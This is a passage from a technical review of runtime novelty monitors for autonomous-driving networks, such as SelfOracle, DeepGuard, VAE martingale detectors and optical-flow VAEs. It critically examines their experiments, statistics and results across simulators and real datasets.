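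Later work from the same group found a shorter useful lead time. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) tested only rain and reports that prediction was about equally good one to three seconds ahead but got worse beyond four seconds.

### DeepGuard and automatic braking

SelfOracle raises alarms but does nothing with them. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, connected a similar monitor to the car's controls, using the same simulator, tracks and steering networks. Their system responds to the size of the reconstruction error:

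- From 0.05 to 0.059, it waits to see whether the error passes, and warns the driver if it goes above 0.055.
- From 0.059 to 0.069, it also slows the car.
- From 0.069 upwards, it adds emergency braking and hands control to the driver.

They chose these levels by watching when the simulated car drifted and crashed, so the levels depend on this simulator and on knowledge of its crashes.

DeepGuard's VAE detected 94% of misbehaviours with Chauffeur steering, 84% with DAVE-2 and 80% with Epoch. SelfOracle's VAE detected 81%, 76% and 76%. Hussain and colleagues compare DeepGuard's 93% (the Chauffeur figure, rounded down) with SelfOracle's 77%, but the 93% is for the best of three steering networks and the 77% is for all three combined. Across all three, DeepGuard detected 511 of 607 misbehaviours, or 84%, with 963 false alarms.

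Even the seven-point difference may not come from a better monitor. The SelfOracle figures in the DeepGuard paper are identical to the published ones, down to the counts of individual windows, while DeepGuard's come from new recordings. The two monitors were therefore tested on different drives and crashes. A proper comparison would require running both on the same recordings.

With the VAE, the automatic responses prevented 88% to 91% of the misbehaviours it had predicted. That is about 85% of all misbehaviours with Chauffeur and about 71% with Epoch. It is less clear how many of these crashes would have happened, because the mildest response is to carry on driving. Proving that braking prevented a crash would require repeating the same drive with the braking switched off.

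Hussain and colleagues also criticise SelfOracle for starting its recovery only after a misbehaviour. They seem to have misunderstood the healing period, which is a stretch of frames after a crash that SelfOracle's evaluation leaves out of the scoring. A real system would respond to the alarm itself.

### Retraining on false alarms

Stocco and Tonella tried to reduce the false alarms by checking each alarm against how well the car is driving. If the reconstruction error is high but the car is close to the middle of the road, the alarm is probably false, and the frame goes into a set for retraining the VAE. Nobody has to label these frames, because an autoencoder's target is its own input.

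As an alternative to the car's position, they used the steering network's uncertainty. They measured it with Monte Carlo dropout, running the network 128 times on the same frame and switching off a different random selection of its units each time. If the 128 steering angles differ widely, the network is uncertain.

During retraining, each frame's weight depends on its reconstruction error, so the frames that the VAE rebuilt worst have the most influence. An earlier version of the method copied the false-alarm frames several times and discarded some of the others. It removed fewer false alarms and did more damage to the reconstruction of frames that had been fine before.

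They also varied the length of the code, because the original SelfOracle VAE compressed each frame to two numbers. The results below are for VAEs trained with squared error, using the uncertainty measure to select frames. False alarms are given as the average number of frames per sunny run, and the catch rate is for predictions made three seconds ahead in rain.

| Numbers in the code | False alarms before | After | Caught before | After | Precision before | After |
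|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 156 | 63 | 66% | 67% | 60% | 73% |
| 4 | 152 | 27 | 81% | 91% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 162 | 14 | 83% | 95% | 68% | 82% |
| 16 | 154 | 16 | 88% | 95% | 70% | 82% |

Lengthening the code from 2 numbers to 16 raised the catch rate from 66% to 88% without retraining. Stocco and Tonella conclude that two numbers were too few to hold the meaningful differences between training images. They did not test codes longer than 16 numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much longer code would start to rebuild unfamiliar frames too well.

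The original VAE's results also varied widely between tracks, which its average doesn't show. Before retraining, the version with two numbers caught every misbehaviour on the Lake track but only 36% on the Jungle track. After retraining, the version with 16 numbers caught 84% on the Jungle track.

The fall in false alarms overstates the benefit of retraining, partly because Stocco and Tonella kept the old threshold for the test. That threshold was the 95th percentile, which flags 5% of frames by construction. In an example from the paper, a three-minute run has 2,340 frames, so 156 false alarms would be about 7% of them. Retraining lowers the errors on sunny frames, so fewer of them exceed the old threshold. In actual use, their method would calculate a new 95th percentile, which would flag about 5% of frames again. The better precision and catch rate in rain do suggest that retraining separates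 familiar frames from dangerous ones more clearly. However, the sunny test used the same tracks as the retraining, and a real car rarely repeats the same lap.

Retraining on frames where the car is driving well is risky. A car in light rain may still be in the middle of the road ten seconds before heavier rain makes it crash. If the VAE learns that light rain is normal, it may respond more slowly to heavy rain. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that the monitor can lose sensitivity this way, although they did not see this in their experiments.

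### Attention maps and uncertainty

Other monitors examine how the steering network responds to the image. ThirdEye (2022), by Stocco, Tonella and colleagues, uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that matter most to the network's output. Chen and colleagues similarly use such maps in place of raw images. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the network's uncertainty, which Stocco and Tonella had used only to choose frames for retraining.

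Both signals address a basic weakness of reconstruction error, which is that a strange cloud raises the error whether or not it affects the steering. The cloud should raise the steering network's uncertainty mainly if it does affect the steering. However, a monitor that uses these signals needs access to the steering network and sometimes a lot of computation. In Stocco and Tonella's simulator, 128 passes per frame left driving quality unchanged, but more passes made it worse. Stocco and Tonella consider ensembles, which compare several separately trained networks, the best source of uncertainty estimates, but expected them to be too slow for a moving car.

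Uncertainty can also miss failures, because a steering network can be wrong while its estimated uncertainty is low. Reconstruction error doesn't depend on that estimate, which is a reason to keep it as a second signal even where uncertainty works better.

### Comparison with a monitor of the whole driving system

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, tested SelfOracle on a harder problem. They used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator with other vehicles on the road. The two scenarios are a motorway where cars cut in and brake, and an intersection where vehicles turn and cross in front of the car. The monitor has to flag every frame within three seconds of a collision.

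Their own monitor, FusionMonitor, estimates the risk of a collision from the positions of detected vehicles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands over the last ten frames. It doesn't use images. They compared it with SelfOracle and with two standard measures of danger. Time to collision uses relative positions and speeds, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets minimum safe distances. The catch rates below are for thresholds meant to flag 5% of frames in safe drives.

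| Monitor | Motorway: frames caught | AUROC | Intersection: frames caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0.711 | 22% | 0.663 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 32% | 0.688 | 27% | 0.668 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 0.782 | 53% | 0.903 |
| FusionMonitor | 47% | 0.872 | 76% | 0.965 |

SelfOracle did surprisingly well for a method that does not model vehicles or speed. This may be because a vehicle about to hit the car fills much of the camera frame, so the background no longer dilutes the vehicle's reconstruction error. But at the stricter 1% threshold, SelfOracle caught only 8% of dangerous frames on the motorway and 24% at the intersection, compared with 18% and 54% for FusionMonitor.

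FusionMonitor has an advantage that the table doesn't show. Cheng and colleagues trained it on labelled collisions from the same two scenarios, 33 on the motorway and 110 at the intersection. They can also retrain it on new simulations similar to those it got wrong. SelfOracle's method needs no collisions for training and could in principle respond to a hazard that no one thought to simulate.

When Cheng and colleagues required ten alarms in a row, SelfOracle detected 12% of the motorway collisions and FusionMonitor 35%. At the intersection, the figures were 44% and 72%. SelfOracle scored higher on the motorway when one alarm was enough, detecting 97% of collisions compared with 81% for FusionMonitor. But a collision drive in that test has about 59 frames in the last three seconds, so a monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would raise at least one alarm in that time in about 95% of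 drives.

### An audit of novelty scores inside the driving model

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar asked whether a monitor needs access to the driving model's internal data. One of the models they tested was VAD, which plans a path from camera images. They ran it on real recordings from nuScenes and counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than two metres from the human driver's or would have hit something the human avoided. About 31% of the 5,119 test frames were failures.

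Their novelty score measures how improbable VAD's internal image features are compared with the features of the training images. It isn't a reconstruction error, but it relies on the same assumption that unfamiliar inputs lead to mistakes.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the front camera's features | 0.500 |
| Novelty of VAD's bird's-eye view of the scene | 0.526 |
| The car's motion and the driving command | 0.753 |
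| VAD's internal planning data | 0.844 |
| The car's motion, the command and the planned path | 0.900 |
| All of the last two rows together | 0.890 |

Image novelty was no better than guessing, with a result of exactly 0.5, probably because the test drives resemble the training drives. VAD fails on them because some ordinary situations are difficult, and a difficult junction need not look unusual. Stocco and colleagues, by contrast, created their crashes by adding weather that the steering networks had never seen, which favours a novelty score. The last four monitors had learned from labelled failures and the novelty scores had not, but that can't explain why image novelty did no better than guessing.

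Novelty was more useful for LaneSegNet, a model that maps the lanes around the car. Novelty in the image features predicted large map errors with an AUROC of 0.679, and novelty in the bird's-eye view did so with 0.729. A monitor that used only the finished map did better, with 0.825.

The planned path has an advantage in the VAD test because the definition of failure depends on it. Advani and colleagues therefore also tried to predict whether the planned path would touch the edge of the road, using a monitor that had no map. Predictions from the car's motion, the command and the path had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.780 for predictions from VAD's internal planning data. For passing within a metre of another road user, the two sets of inputs were almost equal, at 0.703 and 0.705. These results come from recordings in which VAD never controlled the car, so the failures are errors in plans,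 not actual crashes.

Another of their checks would be worth repeating on SelfOracle. The command to turn or go straight was enough on its own to predict errors in VAD's final heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. Similarly, a score that only separates heavy rain from light rain would get a good AUROC in the Udacity simulator, because most of the crashes presumably happen in heavy rain. Comparing windows before a crash with other windows that have the same amount of rain would show whether reconstruction error carries any information about crashes beyond the weather.

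## Detecting rain and painted-line attacks in CARLA

In a CARLA experiment in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), a car approaches a stopped vehicle in the rain. The monitor's only task is to tell heavy rain from light rain, and it must raise an alarm once the rain is heavier than in any training image. It uses the reconstruction error of a VAE, but it reconstructs each frame several times and accumulates the evidence from frame to frame.

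### From ten reconstructions to an alarm

For each camera frame, Cai and Koutsoukos draw $N$ codes from the VAE encoder's distribution, decode them into slightly different images and compute the squared error between each reconstruction and the frame.

They then turn each error into a p-value by comparing it with the errors on calibration frames, which are ordinary frames kept out of the VAE's training. The p-value is the share of calibration frames with an error at least as large:

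$$p_k=\frac{\text{number of calibration frames with error}\geq a_k}{n}$$

Here $a_k$ is the error of reconstruction $k$ and $n$ is the number of calibration frames. If 20 of 2,000 calibration frames have errors at least as large as $a_k$, the p-value is 0.01. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 on ordinary frames and mostly close to 0 on unfamiliar ones.

A martingale combines the $N$ p-values into one number. It works like the winnings from a fair bet that the p-values will be small. If they are in fact independent and evenly spread, the average winnings stay at 1, but many small p-values make them grow very quickly:

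$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{k=1}^{N}\varepsilon\,p_k^{\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets how boldly the bet favours small p-values, and the integral averages over all settings from 0 to 1.

Finally, a running total $S$ carries the evidence from one frame to the next:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\log M_{t-1}-\delta\right)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $\delta$ comes off at every frame, so that ordinary fluctuations don't add up to an alarm. (The printed formula adds $M$ itself, but the experiments use its logarithm because $M$ becomes very large.)

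One of the paper's settings is $N=10$, $\delta=6$ and $\tau=156$. The next table shows what happens with these values if all ten p-values are equal and constant across frames.

| Each p-value | $\log M$ | Change in $S$ per frame | Frames until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.6 | stays at 0 | never |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | stays at 0 | never |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | +1.7 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 19.0 | +13.0 | 12 |

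An error larger than every calibration error gives a p-value of 0 and makes $M$ infinite. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by adding 1 to both the count and $n$.

### Two hundred drives towards a stopped car

In the braking experiment, one network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the stopped vehicle, and a second uses that distance and the car's speed to set the brakes. The car starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h and should stop one to three metres short of the vehicle.

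CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network and the VAE on the same 8,160 images, all with precipitation of 20 or less, and collected another 2,040 images in the same conditions for calibration. In this light rain, the network's distance estimates were off by 0.56 metres on average.

They then simulated 200 drives in which precipitation started between 0 and 10 and steadily increased. It stayed below the limit of 20 in 108 drives and passed it in the other 92. In one of those 92, precipitation passed the limit after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

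With ten reconstructions per frame, the monitor raised no false alarms in the 108 familiar drives and detected all 92 unfamiliar ones. The alarm came an average of 18.65 frames (0.93 seconds at 20 frames a second) after the rain level passed 20. At its starting speed, the car covers 23 to 26 metres in that time, about a quarter of the distance to the stopped vehicle.

The real distance is shorter because the car is already braking. In a normal run, it braked from 97 km/h to a stop in seven seconds. If it slowed evenly, it would travel about 16 metres during a 0.93-second delay starting two seconds into the run. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each simulation at the alarm, so their results don't show whether the warning would have prevented a crash.

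The monitor also reacted before the rain got much heavier. Precipitation rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so it increased by only two to nine points during an average delay. The monitor could apparently distinguish a precipitation setting in the twenties from one just below 20.

### How much the perfect score proves

Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ with a simple search for settings with an average delay below 25 frames. They don't describe a separate set of drives for this search. If they used the same 200 drives, the search could have favoured settings that happened to make no mistakes on them, and new drives might give worse results.

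The test is also short. The 108 familiar drives last about seven seconds each, less than 13 minutes in total. At its stricter threshold, SelfOracle raised about one false alarm in 25 minutes of sunny driving, so it could easily have raised none in a test of this length. A monitor that misses 3% of rainy drives would still have a 6% chance of catching all 92 in the test.

Reconstruction may not have been essential to the result either. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), which trains a network to map ordinary images close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the novelty score. This gives only one p-value per frame, so the martingale combines p-values from the last $N$ frames instead of from $N$ reconstructions. The monitor then compares $\log M$ directly with a threshold. For each $N$, the table gives the setting with the fewest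 false alarms, or the faster one if two tied.

| Method | $N$ | False alarms (108 drives) | Misses (92 drives) | Average delay in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 | 0 | 19.84 |
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.65 |
| VAE | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20.85 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.78 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.29 |

With $N=20$, deep SVDD gave its warning about a quarter of a second sooner than the VAE and took much less computing time. It benefited indirectly from reconstruction, because its network started from the weights of a trained autoencoder.

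### Ten reconstructions of one frame

The martingale's average stays at 1 only if the p-values are independent. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that they are, because the VAE draws the ten codes independently. But all ten codes come from the same frame's distribution, and the detector compares all ten reconstructions with that frame. If the frame is hard to reconstruct, all ten errors will probably be large.

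Suppose an ordinary frame is among the hardest 1% to reconstruct, and its ten reconstructions are so alike that each has a p-value of 0.01. The martingale is then about 180 million. If the ten p-values were independent, the chance of an ordinary frame reaching that value would be at most one in 180 million, but in this example one ordinary frame in a hundred reaches it.

This martingale belongs to a class of betting scores called e-values. *E-values* (2019) shows that multiplying these scores is valid when they are independent. When they may depend on each other in any way, *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that the plain average is essentially the best rule that treats all scores alike. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of about 4.5, and ten identical scores have the same average, so taking ten reconstructions of the frame would add nothing if each gave that score.

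The VAE results fit this explanation. Increasing the number of reconstructions from 5 to 20 in the VAE shortened the average delay by only 1.4 frames, while increasing the number of frames from 5 to 20 in deep SVDD shortened it by 7.6. The comparison is rough because each setting had its own threshold.

The p-values are also dependent because they all come from the same calibration frames. For separate test inputs, Bates and colleagues calculate the resulting correlation as $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.0005 with $n = 2{,}040$ calibration frames. This is probably negligible here compared with the effect of reusing one frame ten times.

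The results of the 200 drives still hold despite the dependence, because the search for $\delta$ and $\tau$ can compensate for exaggerated evidence. But with dependence the theory can't guarantee the false alarm rate, so an engineer would have to find new values of $\delta$ and $\tau$ by trial on each new road or camera.

In a normal drive, the VAE failed to reconstruct a speed-limit sign accurately, so the p-values fell and the running total rose until the car had passed it. All ten reconstructions presumably got the sign wrong in frame after frame, so the monitor counted one harmless object many times. In the slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos points out that VAEs reproduce fine detail poorly and that such detail may not affect the driving network. Koutsoukos proposes weighting each pixel's error by its importance to that network.

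### Black lines on the road

The second experiment used a network that comes with CARLA and drives directly from camera images. An earlier study had found that black lines painted on the road could make this network follow a path the attacker chose. Cai and Koutsoukos trained a new VAE on 506 images without painted lines and calibrated it on 127 more, all from three driving tasks at noon in clear or cloudy weather.

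The researchers then ran 105 drives around a right-hand corner, varying the position and angle of the painted lines. The car crashed in 69 of the drives, and the monitor flagged all 105. The flags therefore marked the paint as unfamiliar but did not distinguish drives that ended in a crash from those that didn't. Treated as crash predictions, they would have been right 66% of the time.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this and leave distinguishing harmful attacks from harmless ones to later research. They also raise the possibility of an attack that deceives both the driving network and the monitor at once.

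The paper gives no false alarm count for drives around the corner without painted lines, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would also have flagged all 105 attacks. With only 506 training images, the VAE might have large errors on many harmless changes, such as a parked car or a shadow. However, the uniformity of those images probably helps it detect thin lines, because ordinary errors vary less and a small rise stands out more.

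### Attacked images and missing distances

Two later papers from the same group use a VAE whose code depends on the distance estimate. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies it to a digital attack that slightly alters many pixels to push the estimate towards 100 metres, even when the stopped vehicle is close. The altered image looks almost the same as the original, so an ordinary VAE might reconstruct it well. The new VAE reconstructs a scene that matches the false estimate, with the vehicle too far away, so the error is large.

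This monitor made no mistakes in 100 normal and 100 attacked drives. With ten reconstructions, its average delay was four or six frames, depending on the settings. The attack requires access to the image data and, according to the paper, may not be possible in the physical world.

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, returned to rain but left a gap between the familiar range (0 to 20) and the unfamiliar one (30 to 100). The monitor again made no mistakes, this time in 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar drives. It also detected every vehicle that was twice the normal size.

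The monitor did worse when the training images left out every distance between 15 and 45 metres. The distance network made large errors in that range, but the monitor missed 11 to 14 of 50 drives, depending on the number of reconstructions. A VAE that has learned to reconstruct the vehicle at 10 and 50 metres may also be able to reconstruct it at 30, as other autoencoders can with blends of two digits. The driving network can therefore fail on an image that the VAE reconstructs well.

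Weighting the errors by each pixel's influence on the distance estimate reduced the misses to two or three in 50. It also raised three or four false alarms in the 50 familiar drives, where the unweighted version had none.

### Scoring the code with a beta-VAE

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) kept the p-values, the martingale and the running total but replaced the reconstruction error. A beta-VAE multiplies the KL term of the training loss by a constant $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ above 1 increases the penalty for storing information in the code, which is meant to make each code number respond to a single feature of the scene, such as rain or brightness.

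An automated search selected a code of 30 numbers and $\beta=1.4$, but the features were still poorly separated. The search's measure of separation, which compares the two code numbers that carry the most information about a feature, reached only 0.0018, where 1 is complete separation.

The researchers next looked for the numbers in the encoder's code whose KL divergence from the prior varied most between training scenes with different rain or brightness. They kept five and used their average divergence as the novelty score. The monitor needs the decoder only during training and uses just the encoder on the road. A second set of scores, based on one code number for rain and one for brightness, indicates which of the two has changed.

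Ramakrishna and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the decoder. They cite Denouden and colleagues for the claim that reconstruction error is unreliable for inputs near the edge of the training data. A single error for the whole frame also doesn't show which feature changed, so explaining an alarm would require a separate VAE for each feature, or 38 for the labels in nuScenes. Running only the encoder also saves memory, although the beta-VAE monitor was slower than the reconstruction monitors in their tests.

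They trained the detector on 4,000 images and calibrated it on 2,000, all from eight CARLA scenes with precipitation and brightness settings of up to 50. In the test scenes, rain, brightness or both rose above 50, or the car drove on a new road. The table compares three versions of the detector. The F1 score covers the familiar scene, the new road and the scene where both rain and brightness changed. Minimum sensitivity is the lower of the sensitivities for rain alone and brightness alone.

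| $\beta$ | Code numbers used | F1 score | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 of 30 | 97.0% | 96% |
| 1.0 (ordinary VAE) | 5 of 30 | 95.8% | 63% |
| 1.0 (ordinary VAE) | all 30 | 85.9% | 73% |

Most of the gain in F1 came from choosing five code numbers, while the higher $\beta$ mainly improved the weaker of the two single-feature results. The paper gives the usual formula for precision as recall, and the one for recall as precision. This doesn't affect F1, which treats the two equally, but it could affect minimum sensitivity, which is based on recall. If the researchers used the formulas as printed, 96% is the share of alarms that were real, and the share of unfamiliar frames detected could be different.

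The average delay was 12.6 frames, or about one second at 13 frames a second. The car was moving at only 0.5 metres per second, so it travelled about half a metre in that time. After an alarm, CARLA's autopilot took over the steering, using exact information from the simulator that a real car would not have.

The experiments don't establish that scoring the code detects unfamiliar scenes better than reconstruction error. For comparison, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained one reconstruction VAE on changes in rain and another on changes in brightness. Both raised alarms on the new road. They counted these alarms as false because rain and brightness were still in their familiar ranges, so the reconstruction VAEs had a precision of about 1%, compared with 46% for the beta-VAE. This is a fair test of whether a detector can identify what caused an alarm, but the road was unfamiliar, and the reconstruction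 VAEs had detected it.

Scoring the code this way may also work poorly in fog. If a frame has so little detail that the encoder returns nearly the prior, the KL divergence is close to zero and the frame looks familiar.

### What simulated rain can show

A simulator lets researchers change the rain while keeping everything else the same, and it records the exact frame in which the rain passes the training limit. Measuring the detector's delay this precisely would be very hard on a real road. Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried their detector on a few short sequences from nuImages, a set of real street photographs, where it flagged 65 of 70 unfamiliar images. They had difficulty finding similar scenes that differed only in the feature of interest, and the data lacked the gradually changing scenes they wanted.

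Rain in the braking experiment changes only the camera image, and Cai and Koutsoukos state that it does not affect the car's physical behaviour. On a real wet road, the tyres have less grip and the car needs more room to stop, so a 0.93-second delay leaves a smaller margin.

The precipitation limit of 20 comes from the choice of training images. A frame at 21 counts as unfamiliar and one at 19 as familiar, even if the distance network does equally well on both. The paper doesn't report how many of the 92 rainy drives ended in a collision, so the perfect score is for recognising heavier rain, not for predicting crashes.

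The braking scenes are also very uniform, since every drive has a stopped vehicle ahead. A program that only counted rain streaks might have done just as well. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tested the same VAE method on other CARLA drives and found it close to chance on fog, snow and darkness.

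## What happens when the monitor meets a different driving dataset

The VAE detector that Cai and Koutsoukos tested in CARLA made no mistakes on 200 drives towards a stopped car. Feng and colleagues rebuilt it, along with the beta-VAE detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues, and ran both on stored footage from Synthia and nuScenes. Stored footage contains few crashes, so researchers mostly use it to check whether a detector's score rises on frames they have labelled as unfamiliar. They can also use it to check whether the score rises for some other reason, such as a new city or a different camera.

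### Two CARLA detectors on stored footage

Feng and colleagues trained one copy of each detector on Synthia and another on nuScenes. The Synthia training set had 27,519 images of dry, daytime driving on straight roads. For nuScenes, they used a small release of ten videos. They tested on the first 48 frames of each video and trained on the remaining 1,870 frames.

In one test, the researchers drew rain over clean test frames from both datasets. Two more tests used Synthia alone. One used rain from the dataset's own simulator, and the other used 60 episodes of hazardous motion, such as a car suddenly appearing in the lane.

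On composited rain, both detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 in Synthia, but the reconstruction detector reached 0.871 in nuScenes. The table lists each detector's precision at the threshold where it detects 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. The last row is the team's own detector, which uses motion instead of appearance.

| Detector | Hazardous motion (Synthia) | Simulated rain (Synthia) | Composited rain (Synthia) | Composited rain (nuScenes) |
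|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction VAE | 0.397 | 0.633 | 0.512 | 0.653 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.413 | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Optical-flow VAE | 0.483 | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.713 |

The nuScenes test has as many clean frames as rainy ones, so a precision of 0.653 means the reconstruction detector also flagged about half of the clean frames. The beta-VAE flagged about 93% of them.

Feng and colleagues had not expected the two older detectors to do better on nuScenes. They suspect the reason is contrast, because white rain stands out more against a dark image. The clean nuScenes test frames are darker than the Synthia ones, with an average brightness of 94.8 compared with 116.9 on a scale of 256 levels.

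A white streak changes a pixel in proportion to the gap between the pixel's brightness and white. That gap averages 160 levels in nuScenes and 138 in Synthia, so a streak the network fails to reproduce adds about 35% more squared error in nuScenes. The lower contrast could explain a weaker signal in Synthia, but fainter rain should only bring the AUROC down towards 0.5. For the AUROC to fall clearly below 0.5, the rain would also have to make some frames easier to reconstruct.

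Another possible explanation is that the nuScenes training and test frames come from the same ten videos. The network had trained on nearly the same streets, in the same light, as in the clean test frames. It may have rebuilt those frames unusually well, which would make any added rain stand out. The test also covers only about 40 seconds of driving, since the nuScenes camera records roughly 12 frames a second. An AUROC of 0.871 from ten short stretches of road is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on other roads. Darkening the Synthia frames before adding the rain would test the contrast explanation directly.

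### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Feng and colleagues next ran the copies trained on nuScenes on the three Synthia tests, and the copies trained on Synthia on the nuScenes test. Two older detectors produced eight results across these four tests, and six of them had an AUROC around or below 0.5. The reconstruction detector did best on nuScenes rain, where its AUROC fell by 0.151 to about 0.72.

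In these tests, the clean and the unfamiliar frames both come from the new dataset, so detecting the change of dataset doesn't improve a detector's score, and the change can make unfamiliar frames harder to distinguish from clean ones. Suppose clean frames from the training dataset have a mean error of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and rain adds 0.0005. If the errors are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.96. In a new city, the network reconstructs everything less accurately, and some scenes much less accurately than others, so clean frames might have a mean error of 0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.003. If rain adds the same 0.0005, the AUROC is only 0.55.

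AUROC also doesn't measure whether a threshold set on the old dataset still works on the new one. In this example, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the old errors is about 0.0025, and 97% of clean frames in the new city would exceed it. The monitor would raise an alarm almost constantly, even if it still ranked rainy frames above clean ones.

Whether those alarms are false depends on what the monitor is for. Feng and colleagues argue that a detector trained in one city should keep working in another, and that a change of background from town to countryside may not warrant an alarm. But a steering network trained in only one city might fail in another, and its operator would want an alarm in that case.

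### Looking at motion instead of appearance

The team's own detector removes most of the background before the data reaches the VAE. It does this by computing optical flow, assuming that a small patch of the image keeps its brightness as it moves between frames. *Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS* (2021), a short paper on the same idea, gives the example of a large object cutting into the car's lane. This can happen against many different backgrounds, and optical flow removes much of that variation.

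Seven consecutive frames give six flow fields. At 25 frames a second they cover 240 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 metres. The detector splits the flow into horizontal motion $h$ and vertical motion $v$ and sends each to its own encoder, which compresses it to 12 numbers. During training, a single decoder rebuilds the flow from all 24. On the road the decoder is unnecessary, because the novelty score uses only the two codes:

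$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_i^h|h)\,\Vert\,p\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{12}\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_i^v|v)\,\Vert\,p\right)$$

Here $p$ is the prior. The optical-flow VAE is therefore a latent-space detector, and its success is not evidence for reconstruction error.

The monitor had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.992 when trained and tested on Synthia. When Feng and colleagues trained it on nuScenes, the largest drop on any Synthia test was 0.026. They report that its average AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 when the dataset changed. That average can't include rain on nuScenes, where the monitor scored only about 0.834 even after training on nuScenes. Training on Synthia lowered its AUROC there by a further 0.053 to 0.064. The monitor still transferred far better than the two older detectors, but its near-perfect scores are for Synthia, a simulated dataset.

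The comparison also favours motion, because falling rain moves. Some of the hazards are questionable. The Synthia training set has no turns, so an ordinary turn at a junction counts as hazardous motion. The nuScenes training videos include fast turns, so a turn is novel only for the copy of the detector trained on Synthia.

### Too many alarms on hazardous motion

The optical-flow VAE had a precision of only 0.483 on hazardous motion, so more than half of its alarms were false, even though its AUROC was at least 0.980. Feng and colleagues traced this to the prior. The usual prior has a variance of 1, but the flow values in the training data vary much less. They replaced it with the variance measured on part of the training set, which for Synthia was 0.01 for horizontal motion and 0.005 for vertical.

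A prior this narrow makes the KL penalty unstable, because the formula divides by the prior's variance. A code number with a mean of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the penalty under the usual prior and 25 under one with a variance of 0.005. The team switched to the squared Wasserstein distance, which for one code number is

$$(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2+(\sigma_q-\sigma_p)^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the encoder's distribution $q$ and the prior $p$. The same mean of 0.5 now adds 0.25 whatever the prior's variance.

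Changing the distance alone raised precision on hazardous motion to 0.667, and changing the prior as well raised it to 0.826. For composited rain in Synthia, changing the distance alone lowered the F1 score from 0.969 to 0.770, but adding the new prior brought it back to 0.948. With the new prior and training on nuScenes, using a sequence of six flow fields instead of a single one raised precision on Synthia's hazardous motion from 0.372 to 0.792.

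Motion is a poor novelty signal for changes in lighting. Kaur and colleagues tested the optical-flow detector on CARLA drives with added weather and found AUROCs of 0.959 for snow, 0.861 for fog and 0.751 for darkness. At a threshold that accepted at least 90% of familiar clips, it detected less than 1% of the dark ones. The beta-VAE did well on darkness (0.956) and snow (0.975) but scored 0.410 on fog, which would be expected if foggy frames produce codes close to the prior.

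### Predicting the hidden half of a clip

In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) looked for novelty in whole video clips. They wanted to sort a fleet's recordings so that human reviewers would see the unusual ones first, such as those showing reckless driving or an unexpected manoeuvre.

The researchers use masked prediction, which hides part of an input and trains a network to fill it in. Their network fills in embeddings, lists of numbers that describe the content of a clip, rather than pixels as some such networks do. The embeddings come from the encoder of Meta's video model *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which the researchers didn't train further.

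The method divides a clip into pairs of frames and blanks out half of the 16-by-16-pixel patches in each pair. The encoder turns both the damaged pair and the intact one into 1,024 numbers. A small network, the predictor, then tries to compute the intact embedding from the damaged one. The novelty score is the cosine distance between the prediction and the true embedding, averaged over the clip:

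$$\text{score}=1-\cos(\hat{z},z)$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the predicted embedding and $z$ is the true one. The score is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It measures the error in reconstructing a description of the scene instead of its pixels, which should make it less sensitive to unimportant detail.

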